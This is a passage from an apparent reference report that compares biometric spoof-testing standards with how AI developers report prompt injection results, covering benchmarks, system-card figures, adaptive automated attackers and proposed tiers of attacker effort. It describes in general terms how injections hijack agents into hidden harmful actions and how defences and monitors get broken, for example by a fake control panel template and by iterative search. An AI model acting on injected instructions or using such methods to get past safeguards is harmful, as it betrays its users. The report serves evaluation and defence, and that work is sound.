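The project has fallen behind that plan. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a first working draft in April 2025, and the comment period closed that June. A year later, the project's official page, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, still listed it as a working draft. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* reports that Allgrove of Ingenium, another test laboratory, predicted in February 2026 that the standard would need almost two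 more years to mature, which would mean early 2028.

Laboratories have begun testing without it. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta launched injection tests based on the European specification in June 2026, with three levels of difficulty. ETSI, another European standards body, already requires testing and documented evidence of injection defences in its rules for identity proofing.

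FIDO has also added an injection requirement, but a much weaker one. Under version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's rulebook, the laboratory checks only the vendor's documentation. It doesn't try to inject anything, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. A vendor could describe a sound defence and implement it badly, which is the sort of failure the spoof test is meant to catch. The rulebook came out about six weeks after the European (CEN) specification but still cites it as unpublished.

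### How quickly do the tests catch up?

Defenders of certification can answer that no test covers everything, and that a certificate is not misleading as long as it states what the laboratory tested and when. The certifier can add new fakes to the list each time it revises the rules, and create a separate test for a new attack route such as injection. A buyer would then treat a spoofing certificate as evidence about one attack route on one date.

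This works fairly well when the new fake fits the existing test. An operator can hold a deepfake video up to a camera like any other video, so FIDO only had to add it to the list in 2023. Even so, the revision history shows no new kinds of attack added in the April 2024 and January 2025 versions.

A new route takes far longer:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| A Common Criteria guide scores an injection attack on a fingerprint system | 2011 |
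| Germany's cybersecurity agency and the EAB examine injection attacks | 2021 |
| CEN publishes its specification | November 2024 |
| iBeta starts testing to that specification | June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25456 is due, according to the original plan | July 2027 |

Counting from 2021 is fairer to the standards bodies, because the 2011 example involved stored fingerprint images rather than deepfakes, and few people were then opening bank accounts with a selfie. Europe still took about three years to publish a specification, and the international standard will have taken at least six. That is too slow for an attack that one person can repeat thousands of times. In the meantime, customers buying a certified product had to rely on the vendor's assurances about injection or pay for their own test.

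A dated scope also helps only if buyers see it. Buyers have to read FIDO's rulebook to learn that the laboratory didn't use silicone masks or inject any video, and few are likely to do so.

FIDO could test products against unfamiliar fakes without waiting for the next revision. Laboratories now send vendors all the recipes in advance, as FIDO requires. If FIDO instead held back two of the 14 species, as NIST held back its attack types, and reported those results separately, buyers would get some evidence of how a product handles a fake its developer hadn't prepared for. The laboratory would still have to know how to make the fake, so the result would not cover a method known only to attackers.

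## How are prompt injection success rates reported today?

AI developers publish most of their prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The tests cover agents, AI systems that use tools such as email, a browser or a code editor to carry out tasks for a user. Each developer decides which attacks to use, how many tries to allow and which safeguards to leave on. The closest thing to a shared test is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI.

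### A benchmark made from a competition

Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions. Dziemian and colleagues analysed one of these in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026). Participants attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios involved agents such as email assistants, shopping bots and smart-home controllers. All the attacks used indirect injection, and an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user.

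In all, 8,648 of the roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded:

8,648 ÷ 272,000 ≈ 3.2%

This rate counts every failed draft of an attack, as if a spoof-testing laboratory counted each gelatin finger it made while still working on the recipe. Participants also kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended, so a longer one would probably have produced more successful attacks.

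Gray Swan then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. One template, which presents the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with little modification on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

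The benchmark reuses attacks of this kind. Anthropic described it in the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AI developers including Anthropic. The July edition had 28 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The scenarios involve coding, other tools, or graphical computer use, in which the agent operates the screen directly.

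The team built the benchmark by removing duplicates from the competition entries and selecting 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. This resembles ISO/IEC's two-phase method for finding biometric fakes that work. A benchmark rate is not comparable with a competition rate because the benchmark excludes failed attempts that the competition rate includes.

### Ten times as likely, or fifteen

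The benchmark score is the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within a given number of attempts. The Opus 5 card gives these figures:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

An attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5 when given 15 attempts, and about 15 times as likely when given one. The best model from another developer was Muse Spark, against which attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

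Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would favour the competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead. Familiarity with the attacks might explain part of it. According to Dziemian, the large developers receive the competition attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to train defences. Gray Swan holds back the rest to protect the benchmark. The arrangement lets developers, including Anthropic's competitors, prepare for attacks much like those in the test, as FIDO's vendors can.

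Being a target in a competition can also make a model look worse, because participants tailor their attacks to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in July. Anthropic now reports benchmark scores only for models that were not targets in the competitions.

By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5 scores 4.8% within 15 attempts, more than double its July score. Besides the new attacks, the September test included a safeguard that sometimes passes requests to an older model. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. Comparing Opus 5's July score with a competitor's September score would overstate Opus 5's advantage.

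The 1.0% is an average over three kinds of task. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. If the worst-species rule from spoof testing applied to kinds of task, the reported figure would be 4.1%. But an attack method, such as the fake control panel, is a closer equivalent of a species. The card gives no rates by method, so a reader can't tell whether one method accounts for most of the successes.

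There weren't many successes to break down. Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs.

Such scores go out of date quickly. Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, came out in October. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, again mostly in graphical computer use. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are one model with two sets of safeguards (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

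### OpenAI's tests rank its models in the opposite order

OpenAI added prompt injection results to its GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct injection attacks, which OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, an AI model that searches for weaknesses in other models. Indirect injection attacks had an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol, about 75 times as high.

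OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three variants, and Gray Swan's benchmark covered all of them:

| Variant | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average success rate | Gray Swan's benchmark in July, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

In OpenAI's tests, Luna is the most resistant of the three, and on Gray Swan's benchmark it is the least resistant. The differences in the first column are small and may not mean much, but those in the second are large. Each ranking may be right for the attacks it is based on, as with the face spoof detectors that NIST tested. A buyer choosing between Sol and Luna would need to know which set of attacks is closer to those their agent will face.

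Before August, OpenAI had published less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the documents that four developers had published by May 2026. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. The test used attacks that were already known. Meta reported results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 agent tasks. Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. According to an earlier VentureBeat article, Google's Gemini 3 documentation gave only relative improvements. Relative improvements are of little use by themselves, since an attack success rate that halved may have fallen from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%.

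### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

Anthropic also runs its own test of agents that use a web browser. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic set up 110 scenarios in which the agent was certain to come across an attack, either in the text of a page or in a screenshot. Professional attackers had written the injections, and a program checked whether each one worked. With ten attempts per scenario, there were 1,100 attempts, and 29 succeeded without safeguards. The successes came from ten scenarios:

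Attempt-level rate: 29 ÷ 1,100 = 2.64%

Scenario-level rate: 10 ÷ 110 = 9.1%

The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, so it can rise but not fall when more attempts are allowed per scenario.

The two rates can also rank models differently. In a test of graphical computer use, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios:

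| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2 of 2,800 (0.07%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Opus 5 | 5 of 2,800 (0.18%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

"Thinking" means that the model reasons before it acts. Fable 5.1 did better on the rate per attempt, and Opus 5 did better on the rate per scenario. The counts are too small to show which model is more resistant, but a developer who chose between the two rates after seeing the results could have presented either model as more resistant.

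In the browser test, Anthropic also measured Fable 5.1 with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes that scan incoming content for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds is about 2.7%, but this bound applies only to similar scenarios and attacks.

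The attackers developed their injections against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on Fable 5.1. The attackers could not adjust them to auto mode, whereas Android's testers calibrate each fake to the phone they are testing. The zero success rate is therefore good evidence that the product resists attackers who reuse existing injections, but weaker evidence that it resists someone who buys access and practises on it.

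Neither figure describes the product in its ordinary state. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, an agent product that always uses the probes, so customers can't get the version without safeguards that produced the 2.64% figure. Customers who turn auto mode off still have the probes, and the card gives no browser rate for the probes without auto mode.

### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

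If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 on an older Gray Swan benchmark, where a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts:

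10 attempts: 1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38%

100 attempts: 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ = 99%

The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Other tests show the same shortfall:

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Practically 100% | 78.6% |
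| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark in July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5.1, browser test | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9.1% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. For Fable 5.1, the first figure is the average over all attempts, and the formula would have predicted successes in about 26 scenarios instead of ten.

The formula fails because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others, so an attacker who has already failed 50 times is probably facing one of the resistant scenarios. Spoof testers have the same problem with repeated tries on one volunteer.

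A very simple model reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. Suppose that 37% of the scenarios never give way and that each attempt in the remaining 63% has the same chance of success. To produce an overall rate of 4.7%, that chance must be 4.7 ÷ 0.63, or about 7.5%. Then:

10 attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) = 34%

100 attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰⁰) = 63%

Three figures can't prove that the scenarios divide so neatly, and a more gradual spread might fit them equally well. The model also doesn't show that the 37% are safe. Injections may still succeed against them on the thousandth attempt, or on the first attempt with a new kind of injection.

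Readers therefore can't work out a model's resistance to a persistent attacker from its single-attempt rate alone. Suppose two agents each fail on 5% of single attempts overall. The first fails 5% of the time in every scenario, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts at any given scenario has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The second always fails in one scenario out of 20 and never in the rest, so more attempts gain the attacker nothing. Its developer would only need to fix that one scenario, whereas the first agent is vulnerable in all of them. A report that gives both the attempt-level and scenario-level rates, with the number of attempts allowed, lets a reader tell the two agents apart.

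### Successes against a different model

Of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 came through a fallback model. Anthropic's products contain classifiers that look for requests about hacking or dangerous biology. When one of these classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer in its place. In the browser test, this happened in about 16% of attempts, which allows a rough comparison:

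Fallback: 21 successes in about 176 attempts, or 12%

No fallback: 8 successes in about 924 attempts, or 0.9%

The attempts that triggered a fallback were not randomly selected and may have included stronger attacks. The fallback made no visible difference on Gray Swan's benchmark. But under the strongest attack in the coding tests, every success recorded against "Fable 5.1" came from a request that an older model answered, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

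A safeguard against one kind of misuse had thus made the product more vulnerable to another, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The rate that includes the fallback is the relevant one for a customer, just as FIDO tests the whole product and not only the spoof detector. But it is misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one. The card gives enough detail to separate the new model's results from the fallback's, but most people who repeat the 2.64% figure won't make that distinction.

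Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Gray Swan found that some earlier test runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures in September. In one coding test, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 19.47% of attempts with thinking and 40.30% without it. Such an error shows why a spoof report has to describe the product's settings.

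### Opus 5 at 0.56% and at 91%

Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade searches for variations of its injections that work and learns from the results, with some human help. Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against older Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new models. Shade gets 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios.

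In the September card, Anthropic added results from a stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on a more varied set of attacks. These are the figures for Opus 5 with thinking:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Original attacker, September, with fallbacks | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, September, with fallbacks | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
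| Stronger attacker, September, with fallbacks and probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

A reader of the July card alone would have thought that prompt injection in coding was close to solved for this model. The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Fable 5.1 had done worse than Opus 5 against the original attacker, which succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but it did better against the stronger one, which succeeded in 56.87%.

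In the last two rows, the assessment of the probes again depends heavily on the choice of rate. The probes reduced successful attempts by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. That reduction is valuable if each failed attempt risks alerting someone, but if the attacker can try 200 times unnoticed, the probes only delay a successful attack.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test but not a realistic threat, because real attackers don't know the exact deployment they are targeting and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a reasonable objection to reading 91% as a forecast, but it is weaker for a product on general sale. An attacker can run a private copy, practise on typical tasks and use only the best injection on the victim. Biometric evaluators assume similar preparation when they look for a golden fake. The attacker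 would still have to guess what files and instructions the victim's agent works with, information that Shade already had.

### The reports against the ISO list

The next table compares the main prompt injection reports on four of the things a reader would look for in an ISO/IEC 30107-3 report.

| | Gray Swan's benchmark | Anthropic's Shade tests | Anthropic's browser test | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tests |
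|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attack type | Rates for three kinds of task, none by attack method | Separate rates for coding and computer use, none by attack method | Number of scenarios broken, none by attack method | Direct and indirect attacks separate, indirect rate is an average |
| Attacker effort | Selected competition attacks, up to 15 attempts | Automated attacker trained on the test scenarios, 200 attempts | Professionals who practised on an older model, 10 attempts | Automated attacker for direct injection |
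| Cost to legitimate tasks | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not shown by the attack rates |
| Independence of the tester | Gray Swan, with developers as partners | Outside tool, published by the developer | Developer | Developer |

The biggest obstacle to comparing success rates is missing information about attacker effort. Anthropic states the number of attempts, but that isn't a sufficient measure of effort, since two versions of Shade had success rates of 2.68% and 90.93% with the same 200 attempts per scenario. The card doesn't report how long the training took, what it cost or how much skill the human helpers needed. A biometric testing laboratory would have to report the equivalent for a gelatin finger. Without this information, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's 3.77% for Sol is better or worse than Anthropic's 2.64% for Fable 5.1. The tasks and safeguards also differed.

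Comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons across tests. Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, faced the same injections in the same 110 browser scenarios, and the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 6.04% for Fable 5 to 2.64% for Fable 5.1. In July, Opus 5 and Sol likewise faced the same selected attacks as each other. These results can show that one model resists a given set of attacks better than another, but not how either would do against an attacker who develops new ones.

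Even a single figure is hard to judge without knowing how much the defense interferes with legitimate tasks. An agent that refused to act on anything it read would get a perfect score, like the spoof detector that rejects everyone. Auto mode stopped every browser attack, but the card doesn't report how often it also stops an action the user wanted, which is the equivalent of the BPCER in spoof testing. The card does report that the model helped with 98.4% of permitted security requests in a coding test, but that test ran without the additional safeguards, so it doesn't measure their false alarms.

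As for independence, the July card says that "we" selected the benchmark's attacks and evaluated the Claude models, while the September card credits Gray Swan with both. Gray Swan sells protection against prompt injection, and some of the developers whose models it ranks helped design its competition. The British and American government institutes have received the full set of competition attacks, according to Dziemian, and can run the complete benchmark without Gray Swan or the developers.

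## Can attacker effort be graded for prompt injection?

The two versions of Gray Swan's automated attacker showed that counting attempts is not enough to grade an attacker. Spoof testers use six factors, each of which has a rough counterpart for prompt injection.

### Six factors for an attack made of text

| Factor in a spoof test | Counterpart for prompt injection | Measurement or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
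| Elapsed time | Hours of work and cost of computing | Measurement |
| Expertise | Skill at devising injections | Judgement for people, partly measurable for AI attackers |
| Knowledge of the target | Knowledge of the model, its instructions and its defences | The tester can record what the attacker knew, but must judge how hard it is to find out |
| Window of opportunity | Number of tries, and what the attacker sees after each | Measurement |
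| Equipment | Automated attack tools | The tester can record the tool, version and settings |
| Access to the victim's trait | Ability to place content where the agent will read it | Judgement, because it depends on how the customer uses the agent |

A laboratory can log working hours and computing bills. The number of queries sent to the target is a poor substitute for either. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a paper on measuring attacks by the computation they use, points out that a step in one attack can take orders of magnitude more computation than a step in another. Query counts also vary widely. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known automated method sends 500 × 512 = 256,000 queries to refine a string of 20 tokens, or word fragments, while the best human attacker in the paper's own study used as few as 50.

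Skill is harder to grade. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with an automated search on 29 scenarios. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A laboratory's results might therefore depend on which "skilled person" it hired. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) rates the complexity of attacks on language models as low or medium according to the skill they seem to need, which is an assessor's opinion.

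Some evidence on how much attacker skill matters comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts that users themselves enter to make a model ignore its safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

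| Model | Universal among random combinations | Universal among expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |

Expertise multiplied the yield by about 12 against Grok and 26 against Gemini. A points table that gave "expert" the same score for every product would not reflect that difference.

An attacker's knowledge has at least two parts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) separates access to the model from knowledge of the particular task. An attacker may have the model's files or only be able to send it queries, and may or may not know the file names and addresses that the victim's agent will handle. Knowledge of the defence matters too. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that reruns an agent's work to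 spot actions caused by injected text. Their search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence and in 95% with information about how MELON worked.

In theory, we can calculate how much feedback helps an attacker. Suppose each blind try succeeds with probability ε. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) shows that an attacker who learns almost nothing from failures needs roughly 1/ε queries, while one who learns a fixed amount from each failure needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). If ε is one in 1,000, the first attacker needs about 1,000 queries, and the second needs about 7 times a constant that depends on the feedback.

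Someone who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant may get no feedback, but can practise on a private copy of the assistant first. Testers would therefore need to set two limits on attempts, one for the practice copy and one for the stranger's assistant.

Placing the content may take no effort or a great deal. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, but only an insider can edit a company's private files. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to something the agent reads. A laboratory could make and state the same assumption, much as the Common Criteria fingerprint guide leaves out the effort of obtaining the victim's print.

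### Existing scales for attackers and attacks

Other organisations have graded attackers or attacks on AI systems, though for different purposes. RAND, an American research institute, has defined attackers by their "operational capacity" and set out five security levels. These levels describe how well a developer protects model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft, not how an agent handles a malicious email.

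Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The last two roughly match the distinction between exploitation and identification, because Anthropic scores ease of use assuming the attacker already has the jailbreak, and scores the difficulty of obtaining it separately.

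According to SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, the score for obtaining a jailbreak depends on whether it is already public, whether a standard effort by a red team (people who attack a system to test it) would find it, or whether it takes specialist work. These three grades could also be used for prompt injection, but a laboratory would need to turn them into test instructions.

### Three draft tiers

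The tiers below are this reference's own illustration, based partly on Anthropic's grades and FIDO's levels. No standards body has adopted them, and the numbers are placeholders.

| | Tier 1: copied attacks | Tier 2: skilled attacker | Tier 3: expert team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One layman | One person who knows published methods and can adapt them | Several specialists |
| Time | One day | One week | Two months |
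| Knowledge | Public attacks only | Whatever an ordinary customer can learn | The agent's instructions and the design of its defences |
| Practice tries per scenario | None | 50 | 1,000 |
| Feedback | None | What the product shows a customer | A full record of the agent's responses |
| Tools | None | AI models on general sale | Automated search with the strongest model available to the laboratory |

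In every tier, the attacker can place content where the agent will read it. Each tier includes the attacks from the tiers below, since an expert team can also copy a published injection.

Nasr and colleagues would probably object to the limits. They assume an attacker with ample computing power and say they aim to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. On this view, a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented computers isn't secure in the way good encryption is. That is the right standard for a researcher who claims to have solved prompt injection. But a certificate can be limited to the narrower claim that a product withstands a certain kind of attacker, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

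### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

*The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with the methods most likely to break it, including an attacker model trained by trial and error and a search in which an AI model repeatedly rewrote injections based on earlier results. Against most of the defences, attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time.

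The team tested prompt injection on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The next table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, first with the benchmark's fixed template and then with the search. PIGuard is a classifier that screens incoming text.

| Model and defence | Fixed template | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
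| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

Three of the four systems would get a perfect score in Tier 1, but their rates against the search range from 49% to 75%. The search could adapt and also had many more tries, and the table doesn't separate these two effects. The medians also leave out scenarios that the search never broke, which makes the resistant systems look easier to attack than they were.

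The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had seen a similar jump in January 2025. For CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed new injections on randomly selected tasks in a simulated office and tested them on other tasks there. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

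CAISI also measured the effect of repeating an attack. It took five malicious goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. Repeating an attack raised the rate by much less than designing a better one did, although the two experiments used different sets of tasks.

Several studies from 2026 confirm that fixed tests overstate how well defences work. *AutoDojo* (2026) achieved much higher success rates than fixed attacks against many defences, using few queries. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that could only query the defended system and read its answers. They found leading defences vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

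The best evidence on attackers of different strengths comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent use a tool unrelated to its task. In one, the attack succeeds if an agent booking a tutoring session records a blood pressure reading. The action is harmless, so a model can't avoid it just by recognising danger. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams searched for a working injection and shared notes. Each agent had 20 queries, for a total of 320.

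The table shows the share of scenarios in which they found one. The first three columns of results allow 150 queries.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
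| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

A stronger attacker more than doubled the success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash with the number of queries fixed at 150. Feedback in the form of the target's private reasoning also raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate as an attacker, from 27% to 39% against another copy of itself and from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon.

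These results are for models, not products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' outside defences. In their smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The tasks and attempt budget also differed, so the defences may explain only part of the difference in results.

An expert attacker doesn't always succeed, either. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended systems and learned from each round. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it stopped every one of about 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works well when the defender knows exactly which information must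 stay secret, but is harder to write for an agent that has to decide which emails to send.

### A discovered attack costs nothing to copy

An attacker has to cast a new gelatin finger from each victim's print, but can paste the same injection into thousands of emails. If an expert team publishes an injection, a layman can use it the next day. The tiers would then be a poor guide to who can carry out the attack, because they describe who found it.

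Kurakin and colleagues measured how much it helps attackers to know strategies that worked on an older Gemini model. They compared attackers who had a file of these strategies with attackers who started with nothing. In a third version, the attackers started with an empty file and added each successful strategy as they moved through the scenarios. The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 150 queries per scenario.

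| Attacker | No strategies | Strategies from an older target | Strategies added during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The prepared file tripled the weaker attacker's success rate and made almost no difference to the stronger attacker's. But even with the file, the weaker attacker did much worse than the stronger one did without it. General strategies can evidently replace some but not all expertise, and a finished injection may replace more.

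The Common Criteria approach deals with part of this objection by scoring discovery and reuse separately. CAISI's experiment already separates the two. The red-teamers found the injections on one set of tasks, and the best one worked 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. The new injections also worked in three other simulated settings. A laboratory could report how many hours experts took to find such an attack and the success rate with which anyone can now use it.

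Because attacks are easy to copy, one discovery can also affect many products. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that broke the most resistant model often worked on the others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. A Tier 3 attack on one company's agent could therefore become a Tier 1 attack on another's.

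Developers can block an injection once it is published. Timm and colleagues therefore expect well-known jailbreaks to work poorly when copied word for word, so they rewrote the ones they borrowed. The underlying trick often still works after rewriting. A Tier 1 test that used only exact copies would be too easy to pass, since anyone can now ask a chatbot to reword them.

The other reply is to regrade attacks as circumstances change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have given attackers something new. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Publishing a prompt injection attack has the opposite effect on the grade that matters to a buyer, because more people can then use the attack. The laboratory would have to add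 it to Tier 1 and retest certified products.

### When the expert is an AI model

AI tools also make it harder to distinguish a layman from an expert. A person with no experience can rent a model to apply the published methods. OpenAI, which uses an automated attacker to test its Atlas browser, says that the attacker becomes more capable as the underlying models improve. A Tier 2 attacker may therefore be as effective as a Tier 3 attacker was a year earlier.

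The draft Tier 2 handles this in much the same way as FIDO handled cheap deepfake tools. Its limits stay the same, but the test gets harder as AI models improve, because the tier allows any model on general sale at the time. To compare results from different years, a laboratory would have to test new products against an older attacker.

Two laboratories can't hire identical human experts, but they can use the same AI attacker by running the same version of a model with the same settings and budget. They might also be able to grade its skill with a separate test. Kurakin and colleagues compared their attackers' results with the same models' scores on ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit software flaws. Gemini 4 Argon was far ahead on both. The two measures matched less closely for the weaker attackers. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%, yet each broke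 only about 3% of scenarios when Gemini 4 Argon was the target. Five attackers are also too few to establish a scale for grading skill.

Outsiders usually can't repeat these tests. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers keep their attack code or trained attackers private for fear of misuse, so others can't run them against the next model.

### Jumps between tiers

A product can block every attack tested at one tier of attacker effort and fail often at the next. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in Claude Code, its programming agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for the product, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

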